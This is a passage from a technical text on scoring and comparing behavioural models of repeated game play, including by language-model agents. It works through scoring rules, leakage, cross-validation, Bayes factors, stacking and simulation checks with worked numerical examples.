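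Dividing all 200 moves at random would give a lead of only about 2.4. Both models would then be fitted to moves from both games, and noisy level 1 would predict about 73% Up, a compromise between the two games. That smaller lead would be the right measure if the question were how well the models predict more play of the same two games.

In these tests, noisy level 1 only applies a frequency from one game to the other. Every comparison should include such a baseline because it can be hard to beat. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had language models play a game in which each player sees a private number, claims that number or a higher one, and may challenge the other's claim. The models bluffed at rates from 11% to 73%. A single fitted bluffing rate for each model predicted its held-out choices at least as well as every equilibrium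 and QRE candidate they tried.

### What the standard error leaves out

The calculation for the penny game assumes that moves are independent. If the 100 moves at X = 4 came from ten matches of ten rounds, with a correlation of 0.1 between rounds of the same match, the standard error would rise from 3.9 to 5.4. An analyst can avoid estimating the correlation by adding up the score differences within each match and calculating the standard error from the match totals.

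When the claim is about new games, each game counts as one observation. The test at X = 4 includes only one game, so extra rounds can't show whether QRE would also score best at X = 2 or X = 20. Supporting such a claim requires many test games and a check of how much QRE's lead varies between them.

Wright and Leyton-Brown's intervals measure only the uncertainty that comes from randomly dividing the same 142 games into folds. They are based on ten such divisions and would shrink towards zero with more, even though the data stayed the same. An interval of ± 0.25 means that the way the games were divided hardly affected the result. To estimate how much the score would change with another 142 games, one would have to resample the games.

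### Log-likelihood or squared error

Log-likelihood has no lower limit, so one move with a tiny predicted probability can decide a comparison. If an agent plays Up 99 times and Down once, a model that gives Up a probability of 0.99999 scores −11.5, nearly all of it from the single Down. A model that gives Up 0.95 scores higher, at −8.1, although its prediction is off by four percentage points and the other model's by only one. If the agent had played Up all 100 times, the scores would have been −0.001 and −5.1. This sensitivity matters a lot for learned agents because they often play almost deterministically, as Foster's language models did with reasoning switched on.

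d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, argue for squared error instead, which is the sum over moves of (predicted probability − recorded frequency)². Wright and Leyton-Brown are among them, though in 2017 they had called log-likelihood the most appropriate measure they knew of. The argument starts from five axioms that a score should satisfy. In the table, one set of probabilities is "closer" to a target than another if it is nearer for at least one move, no further away for any, and never on the opposite side of the target.

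| Axiom | Requirement | Common scores that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample Pareto-alignment | A prediction closer to the recorded frequencies scores better | Error rate, log-likelihood |
| Distributional Pareto-alignment | A prediction closer to the true probabilities scores better on average | Error rate, mean absolute error, log-likelihood |
| Empirical distribution sufficiency | Only the recorded frequencies matter, not the number or order of moves | Total log-likelihood |
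| Counterfactual Pareto-regularity | If new data of the same size are closer to a fixed prediction, its score improves | Error rate, log-likelihood, Brier score |
| Zero minimum | A perfect match scores zero | Error rate, log-likelihood, Brier score |

Squared error satisfies all five. The Brier score is similar, but it compares the prediction with each move separately and then averages the results, so even a perfect prediction gets a positive score if the agent randomises its moves.

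Some of the violations have practical consequences. If six players in ten defect, a model that predicts certain defection has a lower error rate (0.40) than one that predicts exactly 60% (0.48). Mean absolute error, which Manning and Horton used for their two-stage games, can also favour a wrong prediction. If the true chance of defection is two thirds and the test has ten players, predicting 70% gives a slightly lower expected error (0.235) than predicting two thirds (0.243).

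Log-likelihood has two problems as a score. First, its value is hard to interpret. A model that predicts 60% defection scores −6.7 when six players in ten defect, and −5.5 when nine do. The second score is better, even though the prediction was perfect for the first group and far off for the second. Second, log-likelihood can't distinguish between models that give zero probability to a move someone played. Suppose 100 people choose among three moves and pick them 1, 19 and 80 times. One model predicts probabilities of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and another predicts the second move with certainty. Both score minus infinity, although the first is nearly perfect and the second is terrible. Squared error does distinguish them, giving 0.0002 for the first and 1.3 for the second.

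The choice of scoring measure also changes how models rank on real data. d'Eon and colleagues scored three models on data from an experiment in which two players each name an amount, both receive the lower amount, and whoever named more pays the other a penalty. When the penalty was high, 76% of people made the equilibrium choice. Nash equilibrium ranked first by error rate, second by squared error and last by log-likelihood, because it gave zero probability to every other choice.

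But much of this argument doesn't affect which of two models scores better on the same record. The Brier score fails two axioms, yet it gives the same difference between any two models as squared error does. Subtracting the best attainable log-likelihood from every model's score makes a perfect match score zero and doesn't change the ranking either. In the penny game at X = 4, QRE then falls 0.1 short of the best constant, and noisy level 1 falls 5.3 short.

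The alignment axioms concern rankings, but log-likelihood violates them only when a model gives some move zero probability. If every model gives every move a positive probability, log-likelihood and squared error both satisfy the two axioms, so we can't use them to decide which score to believe when the scores disagree. In the penny game, QRE has the smallest squared error (0.001), followed by noisy level 1 (0.039) and equilibrium (0.051). Log-likelihood puts equilibrium ahead of noisy level 1, by a negligible 0.1. The recorded frequency of 0.66 lies between equilibrium's prediction of 0.5 and noisy level 1's prediction of 0.8, so neither is "closer" in the axioms' sense.

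One positive reason to keep log-likelihood is that, if one of the candidate models is correct, the likelihood contains all the information in the data about which one it is. d'Eon and colleagues fairly object that simple models of behaviour are nearly always wrong to some extent. A stronger reason, for learned agents, is that squared error needs several observations of the same situation to calculate a frequency, and by round 40 of a match the exact history has probably occurred only once. Log-likelihood adds up the scores of successive moves, each given the history before it. d'Eon and colleagues accept that their axioms about interpretation have little force when each situation yields only one observation.

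Log-likelihood is also more sensitive than squared error to rare moves, which may be the ones an analyst cares about most. Suppose an agent defects once in every 100 rounds, and two models give defection probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. Over 1,000 rounds, the first model's log-likelihood is higher by 22, but the squared errors differ by only 0.00003. The tenfold difference in predicted probability matters to someone who needs to prepare for a sudden defection.

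For learned agents, log-likelihood is the better main score, with two precautions. The first is to mix every model's prediction with a little uniform play, say 1%. With two possible moves, no single move can then lower a model's score by more than 5.3. In the example with 99 Ups, this changes the scores to −5.8 for the nearly certain model and −8.5 for the other, which reverses the ranking. d'Eon and colleagues object that mixing adds a parameter and no longer tests the original model, so the analyst should fix the amount before seeing the test data and use it for every model. The second precaution is to also report squared error wherever the same situation recurs often enough. If the two scores rank the models differently, the analyst should look for the few moves that cause the disagreement.

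### Errors that make scores too good

Leakage occurs when information about the test moves gets into the training data. Suppose an agent adopts a habit at the start of each match, playing Up 90% of the time in half of its matches and 10% in the rest. If the analyst assigns single rounds to folds at random, a model with a separate frequency for each match can learn these habits and get a normalised likelihood of 0.72 on the test rounds. Before a new match begins, there is no data on which habit the agent will adopt, so the model can score no better than 0.50. Assigning each whole match to a single fold prevents this leakage. If the aim is to forecast the rest of a match already under way, the model may use that match's earlier rounds but not its later ones.

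Leakage can also come from near-duplicates. If a language model's identical replies to one prompt fall on both sides of the split, a flexible model can match those in the test data to those in the training data. Games can be duplicates too. The penny game at X = 7 is equivalent to Foster's version, so training on the first and testing on the second would not test a new game.

When the behavioural model is itself a language model, its original training data may have included the test results. This was possible in Manning and Horton's case, because their test games came from a well-known paper published long before GPT-4o. It was probably not a serious problem there, because without their instructions GPT-4o's average error for the first player was 0.52, much larger than one would expect if the model were reproducing the published results.

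Held-out testing can't detect a recording error that affects the training and test data alike. In the first release of their work, Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited replies to 1,024 tokens. Some models reached the limit before answering and returned nothing, and the software silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. In one game, where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves were artefacts of truncated replies. A behavioural model could score well on such data by predicting the software's default move, so an analyst has to check the raw replies to find the error.

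Choosing a model by its test score makes the chosen model look better than it is, as in the program searches for repeated play. This can happen without a formal search, when an analyst scores a neural network, changes its size, scores it again and keeps the better version. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared all 29 variations by their scores on the same games, so the highest score is probably a little too high as well.

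The same bias arises when an analyst trains a network several times from different random starting points and reports the run with the best test score. If the runs are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten will look about 3 better than the average run, more than half of QRE's lead over noisy level 1 at X = 4. The analyst should report the average over all runs or choose a run without using the test data.

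Nested cross-validation removes this bias by making every choice inside the training data. Suppose an analyst wants to choose among 20 settings for a network, using ten outer folds for the final score and five inner folds for the choice:

1. Set aside one outer fold and divide the remaining data into five inner folds.
2. Score all 20 settings by ordinary cross-validation on the inner folds, and choose the best.
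3. Refit the network with that setting on all five inner folds.
4. Score it once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat with the other nine outer folds and add up the ten outer scores.

This takes 1,010 fits, since each outer fold needs 100 to choose a setting and one more to refit. The inner folds must follow the same rule as the outer ones, so if the claim is about new games, both must keep each game's data in one fold. Different outer folds may choose different settings, so the final score measures the whole procedure of choosing and fitting a network, not any one network. To get a single network for later forecasts, the analyst runs the choice once more on all the data. The same method works for choosing a level-0 rule, a model's features or the best of several training runs, as long as all of these choices are made inside the loop.

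## Comparing the models by Bayesian methods

In cross-validation, the analyst gives each behavioural model its best-fitting parameter values and tests the resulting predictions. Bayesian methods instead use every parameter value, weighted by its probability. The analyst can then score the predictions a model made before it was fitted to any data, estimate held-out scores from a single fit, and combine records from many agents.

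### Averaging over the prior

A prior is a probability distribution over a model's parameter values, which the analyst chooses before seeing the data. Bayes's rule gives the posterior by multiplying each value's prior probability by the probability of the recorded moves under that value, then rescaling the products to add up to 1. In the penny game at X = 9, noisy level 1 plays Up with probability 1 − ε/2, where ε is the share of random moves. If the prior makes every ε from 0 to 1 equally likely, the invented record of 80 Ups in 100 moves gives a posterior with mean 0.41 and standard deviation 0.08.

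The marginal likelihood is the probability of the whole record, averaged over the prior:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | ε) p(ε) dε

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods. If the analyst thought the two models equally probable before seeing the data, it also equals the odds between them afterwards.

This averaging penalises flexible models. *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018) explains that a large parameter space usually contains large regions that fit badly, and these lower the average. Suppose Row had played Up 52 times in 100. Noisy level 1 with ε = 0.96 would have a log-likelihood of −69.23, slightly better than equilibrium's −69.31. But most other values of ε predict far more Ups, so noisy level 1's log marginal likelihood is only −71.05, and the Bayes factor favours equilibrium by nearly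 6 to 1.

With the actual 80 Ups, noisy level 1 has a log marginal likelihood of −51.65 and equilibrium still has −69.31. The log Bayes factor is 17.66, so the record is about 47 million times as probable under noisy level 1 as under equilibrium.

If the analyst instead assumes that errors are rare and gives ε a uniform prior between 0 and 0.1, Down has a probability of at most 0.05, although Row played it 20 times in 100. With the same data and model formula, this change of prior lowers the log marginal likelihood of noisy level 1 to −66.85 and the log Bayes factor to 2.46, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 12.

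This sensitivity is reasonable if the prior is part of the theory. "Row seldom errs" is a different claim from "Row errs at some unknown rate", and 20 Downs are evidence against the first. The sensitivity is a problem when the analyst has no good reason for the prior's range. This is likely for the precision λ, because its size depends on the units of the payoffs. The table includes the model in which Row responds with precision λ to a coin-flipper, under three uniform priors on λ. The last column gives a leave-one-out score, for which the model predicts each move from the other 99.

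| Model at X = 9 | Prior | Log marginal likelihood | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | no parameters | −69.31 | −69.31 |
| Noisy level 1 | ε from 0 to 1 | −51.65 | −51.04 |
| Noisy level 1 | ε from 0 to 0.1 | −66.85 | −64.98 |
| Logit response to a coin-flipper | λ from 0 to 1 | −51.89 | −51.07 |
| Logit response to a coin-flipper | λ from 0 to 10 | −54.19 | −51.07 |
| Logit response to a coin-flipper | λ from 0 to 100 | −56.49 | −51.07 |

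Each tenfold widening of the range for λ lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, because the added values all predict Up almost every time. With a range from 0 to about 37 million, the model would do no better than equilibrium. A vague enough prior makes the comparison favour the simpler model almost regardless of the data, which statisticians call Bartlett's paradox. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (2022) mentions the paradox when arguing that predictive scores typically depend less on the prior.

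The last column supports that claim for λ, since 99 moves are enough to rule out the extreme values. But a prior that excludes the right values still lowers the leave-one-out score, which drops by 14 when ε is limited to 0.1.

### Leave-one-out scores from a single fit

The leave-one-out score estimates the expected log predictive density, or elpd, which is the log-likelihood a fitted model would achieve on average on new data of the same size. Its formula is

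elpd ≈ Σ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where yᵢ is one move and y₋ᵢ is all the others. Each term averages the model's prediction over the posterior from the other moves, so an exact calculation for 100 moves takes 100 fits.

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, approximate all the terms from one fit. A program first draws a few thousand parameter values from the full posterior. Removing a move from the data divides the posterior weight of each value by the probability that value gave to the move. The program can therefore reweight the existing draws instead of fitting the model again, a technique called importance sampling. The estimate becomes

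p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) ≈ 1 / (average of 1/p(yᵢ | θ) over the draws θ)

Suppose there are only two draws, ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, which give Down probabilities of 0.15 and 0.25. Their ordinary average is 0.20. For a held-out Down, the formula gives a lower value, 0.1875, because leaving out that Down makes the smaller error rate more plausible.

The approximation fails when a few draws give the omitted move a tiny probability and so get very large weights. To reduce this problem, Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard description of long tails, to the largest fifth of the weights for each move and replace those weights with smoothed ones. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, indicates how reliable the estimate is. The estimate converges quickly when k̂ is below 0.5 and has performed well in practice up to about 0.7. Above 0.7, they advise refitting the model without that move,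 using ordinary cross-validation with several folds, or choosing a model that is less sensitive to single moves.

For noisy level 1 with ε uniform from 0 to 1, we can calculate the true tail shape. If 20 of 100 moves are Down, it is 1/21, or about 0.05, for each Down. If only one is Down, it is 0.5 for that move, which is the first threshold. Problems are therefore likely at the rare moves of agents that play almost deterministically.

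When the approximation works, it saves a lot of time. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives an example with 105 protein datasets, where exact leave-one-out would have taken 125 days and ten-fold cross-validation about 5 days. The approximation took less than a minute, though several observations had a k̂ above 0.7.

### Shortcuts that count parameters

The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, need only the best log-likelihood, ln L, and the number of fitted parameters, d. On the log-likelihood scale they are

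AIC score = ln L − d

BIC score = ln L − (d/2) ln n

where n is the number of observations. Software usually multiplies these scores by −2, so that lower is better, and often does the same with leave-one-out scores.

For noisy level 1 at X = 9, ln L is −50.04. The AIC score is −51.04, which matches the leave-one-out score to two decimal places. The BIC score is −52.34, fairly close to the marginal likelihood of −51.65 under the wide prior. In large samples from well-behaved models, AIC approximates leave-one-out scoring and BIC approximates the log marginal likelihood. But BIC does not use a prior, so it gives the coin-flipper model a single score, while the table lists three marginal likelihoods for that model.

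Both criteria measure complexity by the number of parameters, as Gronau and Wagenmakers point out. This is a poor measure for a neural network whose training stopped early, or for a program with constants already tuned by a search. BIC also depends on n, the number of observations, and it is unclear what counts as one observation in repeated play. If the 100 moves came from ten matches, the penalty per parameter would be 2.30 if n is the number of moves and 1.15 if it is the number of matches.

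A later criterion, WAIC, uses the whole posterior and measures complexity by how much the log-probability of each move varies across it. WAIC approaches the leave-one-out score as the data grow, but Vehtari and colleagues found it less robust when priors are weak or individual observations are influential.

### What to leave out in repeated play

Leave-one-out scoring assumes the observations are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information once the parameters are known. In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) call for particular care when data have a time structure or come in groups, and both are true of data from repeated games.

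If an analyst leaves out round 5 of a 30-round match, the model still learns its parameters from rounds 6 to 30, which include the opponent's reactions to round 5 and the agent's reactions to those. The score then measures how well the model fills in a missing move rather than how well it forecasts future moves. The same is true whenever single moves are held out at random.

Leave-one-match-out scoring treats all the moves of a match as one observation. It suits forecasts of new matches, but it makes the importance-sampling shortcut less reliable, because removing 30 moves changes the posterior much more than removing one. Vehtari and colleagues make the same point about leaving out all of a person's data. If k̂ is too high, the analyst should refit the model on folds made of whole matches.

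Leave-future-out scoring suits forecasts within a match because each prediction uses only earlier rounds. The analyst fits the model to the first few rounds, predicts the next round, adds that round to the data and continues. The analyst has to choose how many rounds to start with, and with fewer rounds the first predictions depend more on the prior.

### Parameters that differ between agents

When there are several agents, an analyst can fit a hierarchical model, which gives each agent its own parameters, assumes that these come from a group distribution, and estimates that distribution at the same time. This is a compromise between fitting one set of parameters to all the agents, which ignores their differences, and fitting each agent separately, which gives poor estimates when the records are short.

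Suppose the agents' chances of playing Up follow a beta distribution that carries as much information as ten earlier moves, eight of them Up. If one agent plays Up 5 times in 10, its estimated chance of playing Up is (8 + 5)/20 = 0.65, between its own frequency of 0.50 and the group mean of 0.80. If it plays Up 50 times in 100, the estimate is 58/110 = 0.53, because the longer record outweighs the group information. For an agent with no record, the model averages its predictions over the group distribution.

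When all the agents are copies of one language model with the same prompt, the spread of the group distribution reflects random sampling and differing match histories rather than lasting differences between individuals. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* estimated the variance between such copies to be close to zero, and the vague priors it used for people gave unstable group estimates for the copies.

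Data from more copies of one language model also can't replace data from several models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treated five language models as subjects in three individual decision tasks. In one, a card-gambling task, all five had higher fitted learning rates than the human participants.

### The share of agents following each model

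Different behavioural models may also describe different agents. A simple group comparison adds up the log Bayes factors of all agents. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* rejects this method for its participants because the method assumes that the same model generated everyone's data. A single agent can also decide the result. If the log Bayes factor is 1 in favour of QRE for each of nine agents and 12 in favour of noisy level 1 for a tenth, the total favours noisy level 1 by 3, which is a Bayes factor of about 20.

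Random-effects model selection instead estimates the share of agents that follow each model. It starts from a prior over the possible shares and repeatedly updates the estimated shares, as in the earlier mixture of fixed strategies, but uses each agent's marginal likelihoods in place of the match probabilities. *VBA* describes a software toolbox for this method and lists three results: the estimated shares, the model probabilities for each agent, and each model's exceedance probability, which is the probability that it is more common than every other candidate.

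Suppose the records of seven out of ten agents clearly favour QRE and the other three clearly favour noisy level 1. If we treat all shares as equally likely beforehand, the expected share of QRE is 8/12, or 67%, and the exceedance probability of QRE is 0.89. But a split of 7 to 3 is also quite likely if the two models are equally common.

The protected exceedance probability allows for this. It uses the Bayesian omnibus risk, which *Testing covariance models for MEG source reconstruction of hippocampal activity* defines as the posterior probability that all the models are equally frequent. With K models,

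protected probability = (1 − risk) × exceedance probability + risk/K

If we give equal and unequal shares the same prior probability, the risk in this example is 0.56, so the protected probability for QRE is 0.44 × 0.89 + 0.56/2 = 0.67.

A protected probability near 1 means only that one candidate is probably the most common among the agents. With enough agents, a candidate with a 51% share would get a probability that high. Like the strategy classifier's probabilities, the protected probability doesn't show that the winning model fits well.

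For copies of one language model, the "population" is the set of matches that this model might play with this prompt. If 100 copies all favour QRE, the protected probability will be almost 1, but that is not evidence about a different language model. The assumption that one behavioural model describes everyone is more plausible for copies than for people, so adding up the copies' log Bayes factors may be reasonable. An exception is an agent that settles into different strategies in different matches. The estimated shares are then useful, but they are shares of matches rather than of agents.

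### Which score to trust

The marginal likelihood and the leave-one-out score both measure prediction, but from different starting points. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, write the marginal likelihood as a chain of predictions:

p(data) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

With ε uniform from 0 to 1, noisy level 1 first gives Up a probability of 0.75. If Row plays Up, the next prediction rises to 0.78, and if Row plays Down, it falls to 0.67. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities predicted this way for all 100 recorded moves. It therefore measures how well a model and its prior predicted the data from the start, whereas leave-one-out scoring estimates how well a fitted model will predict the next observation.

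*On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) proves a closer connection. The log marginal likelihood per observation equals the average log score per left-out observation, averaged first over every possible set of p left-out observations and then over all values of p. For example, if a model treats all frequencies of Up as equally likely and Row plays Up twice, the model gives a move probability 2/3 when only that move is left out, and 1/2 when both are. Multiplying 2/3 by 1/2 gives the marginal likelihood, 1/3.

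The marginal likelihood gives predictions made with no data as much weight as predictions made with all but one observation, which explains its sensitivity to the prior. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to use test sets as large as the whole dataset. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) shows that models with a higher marginal likelihood can predict new data worse.

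Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that a prior can express a psychological theory, and that the result should then depend on it. If the prior is uncertain, the analyst can try several reasonable ones and report whether the conclusion changes. They add that leave-one-out scoring also uses priors, and that the prior for one experiment may be the posterior from an earlier one.

One compromise is to count only predictions made after a training phase, as Fong and Holmes suggest. Lotfi's "conditional marginal likelihood" is similar. Suppose the first 20 of Row's 100 moves include 16 Ups. Given those moves, the remaining 80 have a log-probability of about −40.9 under the coin-flipper model, whichever of the three ranges for λ the analyst chooses. The differences of 2.30 and 4.61 disappear because they came entirely from predictions of the first 20 moves.

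The main criticism of leave-one-out scoring is that it gives only limited support to a simple model that is exactly right. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) demonstrate this with data that match a simple law perfectly. One of their examples fits the penny game. Suppose Row plays Up exactly half the time, and we compare equilibrium with a model that treats every frequency of Up as equally likely beforehand. The Bayes factor for equilibrium is 8 after 100 moves, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. Its leave-one-out lead stays at about 1 in total log score, a ratio of 2.7. The flexible model's estimate of the frequency approaches one half as moves accumulate, so its disadvantage per move shrinks in proportion to the number of moves and the total stays about the same.

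Vehtari and colleagues reply that by then the two models make practically the same predictions, so it hardly matters which one the analyst uses. They also object that Gronau and Wagenmakers ignored the uncertainty in the scores. Gronau and Wagenmakers think the difference matters because researchers in mathematical psychology want to know which theory is right. Holding out a different game can settle part of this disagreement, because equilibrium makes a prediction for Row at X = 4, while a frequency estimated at X = 9 gives no prediction there without a further assumption.

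Vehtari and colleagues' second objection is that usually none of the candidates is true, yet the Bayes factor still settles on one as data accumulate. They write that "marginal likelihood will always confidently select the wrong model". Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that Bayes's rule only compares how plausible the candidates are, which doesn't require any of them to be true. If the best candidate fits badly, they say, researchers should develop better ones. They add that the same objection would apply to a model's parameters, since none of their values may be exactly true either, yet leave-one-out scoring uses Bayes's rule to average over those values.

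That answer justifies Bayes factors as a measure of relative support, but doesn't show that they are a good guide to prediction. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* compared these methods for choosing among models of evolution. It judged Bayes factors inadequate for finding the model closest to the truth, and preferred leave-one-out scores. Held-out scores should be the main measure for forecasting how a learned agent plays. Bayes factors are more useful for testing a theory that specifies its parameters in advance, such as a claim that an agent errs in fewer than one move in ten.

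### Averaging models when none is true

An analyst can combine the predictions of several models instead of choosing one. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability. This works well if one of the candidates is true, but can perform poorly if none is.

For example, Row played Up 66 times in 100 in the invented record at X = 4. Equilibrium predicts 50% and noisy level 1, with ε still at 0.4, predicts 80%. Their log-likelihoods are almost equal, so model averaging gives them weights of 0.53 and 0.47, and the combined prediction is 64%. A longer record with the same 66% of Ups would make the forecast worse. After 1,000 moves, equilibrium's weight would be 0.79 and the combined prediction 56%. After 10,000 moves, nearly all the weight would be on equilibrium and the prediction would be 50%.

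Vehtari and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best leave-one-out score:

maximise Σᵢ log Σₘ wₘ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, model m)

The weights wₘ can't be negative and must add up to 1. In this example, stacking gives equilibrium a weight of 0.47 and noisy level 1 a weight of 0.53. The combined prediction is 66% and stays there as the record grows. For repeated play, the terms in the sum should be whole matches or future rounds, for the reasons given earlier.

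Stacking weights do not measure how plausible each model is. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) illustrate this with 10 successes in 20 trials and three models, which restrict the chance of success to below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. With prior probabilities proportional to the widths of these ranges, the middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99. Stacking still gives it a weight of zero, because an equal mixture of the two outer models, though each is implausible by itself, predicts the left-out trials slightly better. The mixture assigns each left-out trial a probability of 0.498, compared with 0.479 under the middle model.

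Stacking also cannot capture a pattern that all the candidates miss. At X = 9, equilibrium and noisy level 1 still predict Up 50% and 80% of the time, so the weights from X = 4 again give 66%, although Row played Up 80% of the time. Neither model's prediction depends on the size of the prize, so the prediction of a fixed mixture of them doesn't either. Vehtari and colleagues suggest expanding the model as an alternative to averaging, which in this example means adding a candidate whose prediction does depend on the prize, such as QRE.

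## Checking whether the winning model reproduces the play

The comparisons so far rank the candidates only against one another, so one of them comes first even if all of them describe the agent badly. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that the winner should also be tested independently of its rivals. In this generative check, the analyst lets the fitted model play by itself and looks for the pattern in the agent's play that the model is supposed to explain. If the pattern is missing, the analyst rejects the model, however well it ranked. Palminteri and colleagues surveyed studies of learning and decision-making and found that up to 82% of those that used computational models reported no such simulations.

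### Why predicting a move is easier than playing a match

A bad prediction in round 5 doesn't affect a model's later predictions, because it predicts round 6 from what the agent actually did. When the model plays by itself, it bases each move on its own earlier moves, so errors can build up.

The totals in the invented record at X = 9 don't determine the order of the moves. Suppose the 80 Ups and 20 Downs begin and end with Up and contain only 12 switches. A model that doesn't use the payoffs and repeats the last move with a fixed probability fits best when that probability is 87/99, or 0.88. Its log-likelihood over the last 99 moves is −36.6, compared with −49.8 for QRE and noisy level 1, which both give Up a probability of 80% in every round.

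But if we start the repetition model with a coin flip and let it play, Up and Down are equally likely in every round, so its matches average 50% Up. QRE and noisy level 1 reproduce the record's 80% Up but switch moves 32% of the time, compared with 12% in the record. A model with two repetition probabilities, 0.92 after Up and 0.70 after Down, reproduces both of the record's figures and scores −33.5.

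Palminteri and colleagues compare the repetition model to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. The forecast beats chance, but nobody could use it to simulate a year of weather. They show this with simulated choices from a value learner. One of two symbols gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 15 rounds. A repetition model, which ignores rewards, predicted the choices better than win-stay lose-shift did. When the repetition model played by itself, its choices did not respond to the swap.

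Despite such a failure, the repetition model could still be useful for predicting the next move of a match under way. It would be useless for predicting a whole match in advance, or play against a new opponent, because the real history isn't available then.

### Running the check

1. Before fitting, choose a few statistics that can be calculated from the moves without any model. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend some that capture overall performance and some on which the candidates differ. For a repeated game, these might be the share of each move, the rate of switching and the average payoff.
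2. Decide how close the simulated values must be to the real ones.
3. Draw parameter values from the fitted model and simulate as many matches and rounds as the data contain. If the real opponent reacted to the agent, its program has to react to the simulated moves too, so a recording of its moves is not enough.
4. Calculate the statistics for the real and simulated play with the same code.
5. Repeat the simulation for the leading rivals. A pattern that every candidate reproduces can't explain why one of them won.

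A fitted model will match some statistics automatically. If an agent plays Up in 80 of 100 rounds, QRE fitted to those rounds will produce 80% Up, whatever the agent's reasons. The check therefore needs at least one statistic that the fit doesn't guarantee, or data from another game.

The tolerance in step 2 matters because a significance test becomes stricter as data accumulate. With 15,000 independent moves, the standard error of a frequency near one half is 0.4 percentage points, so a model would fail the test even if it were off by only one point. With a fixed tolerance, the model fails only if the mismatch is large enough to matter to the analyst.

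### A winner that fails

In August 2026, Aamir Sohail and colleagues reported such a check in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They tested 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people in two games. Each agent was a separate run of DeepSeek's chat model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, all now over a year old.

In the inspection game, 399 agents and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that used influence play as the employer. Some agents received a strategic prompt to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-5, which reasons without being prompted to, received only the ordinary prompt. The candidate models were value learning, fictitious play, influence play and a constant probability of working.

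For each group, Sohail and colleagues chose the model with the best leave-one-out score and simulated 2,000 datasets from it. They compared the simulated and real data on the share of rounds in which the employee worked, the share in which it switched moves, and its average payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistic passed if more than 97.5% of the simulated group averages fell within 0.05 of the real one. The normalised likelihoods in the table are calculated from their leave-one-out scores.

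| Group | Winning model | Normalised likelihood | Working, real / simulated | Switching, real / simulated | Payoff, real / simulated | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 0.54 | 0.336 / 0.352 | 0.455 / 0.479 | 0.545 / 0.524 | All |
| DeepSeek | Value learning | 0.95 | 0.014 / 0.662 | 0.004 / 0.066 | 0.359 / 0.542 | None |
| DeepSeek, strategic prompt | Fictitious play | 0.70 | 0.396 / 0.342 | 0.393 / 0.396 | 0.502 / 0.530 | Switching, payoff |
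| Gemini, strategic prompt | Influence play | 0.69 | 0.234 / 0.261 | 0.223 / 0.292 | 0.448 / 0.465 | Working, payoff |
| GPT-4.1 | Value learning | 0.84 | 0.048 / 0.591 | 0.044 / 0.091 | 0.371 / 0.518 | None |
| GPT-4.1, strategic prompt | Influence play | 0.56 | 0.466 / 0.436 | 0.696 / 0.687 | 0.556 / 0.521 | All |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 0.57 | 0.343 / 0.324 | 0.531 / 0.426 | 0.533 / 0.516 | Working, payoff |

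The table leaves out Gemini with the ordinary prompt because no learning model beat the constant probability there.

DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt worked in 1.4% of rounds, but the value learner fitted to its play worked in 66%. The ranking did not show this mismatch. Value learning beat the constant probability by 99.5 in log score, about four standard errors, and gave the average move a probability of 0.95, mainly because an agent that almost always shirks is easy to predict. For people, the winning model gave the average move a probability of only 0.54, but it passed on all three statistics.

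The simulated value learner worked more often as the match went on. A likely reason is that the real agents hardly ever worked, so their records contain almost no information about what they would do after working had earned them something. A simulated agent sometimes works by chance, earns something and then works more often. The higher simulated payoff, 0.54 compared with 0.36, fits this explanation.

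The winning model for GPT-5 failed only to reproduce how often GPT-5 switched moves. GPT-5 switched in 53% of rounds, while the simulated agents switched in 43%. An agent that works in 34.3% of rounds and chooses independently each time would switch in 45%, so GPT-5 alternated more than chance would produce. This suggests that the model lacks a tendency to avoid recent moves. An analyst could add one by giving a negative weight to what Wilson and Collins call a "choice kernel", a running record of how often the agent has chosen each option. The extended model would then need testing on new matches, because the analyst would have chosen the extension after seeing the old ones.

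The tolerance of 0.05 is lenient when the true rate is close to zero. DeepSeek switched in 0.4% of rounds, so a model that switched in 5% could have passed despite switching about twelve times as often. The check also compares group averages, so it wouldn't detect a model that got the differences between agents wrong.

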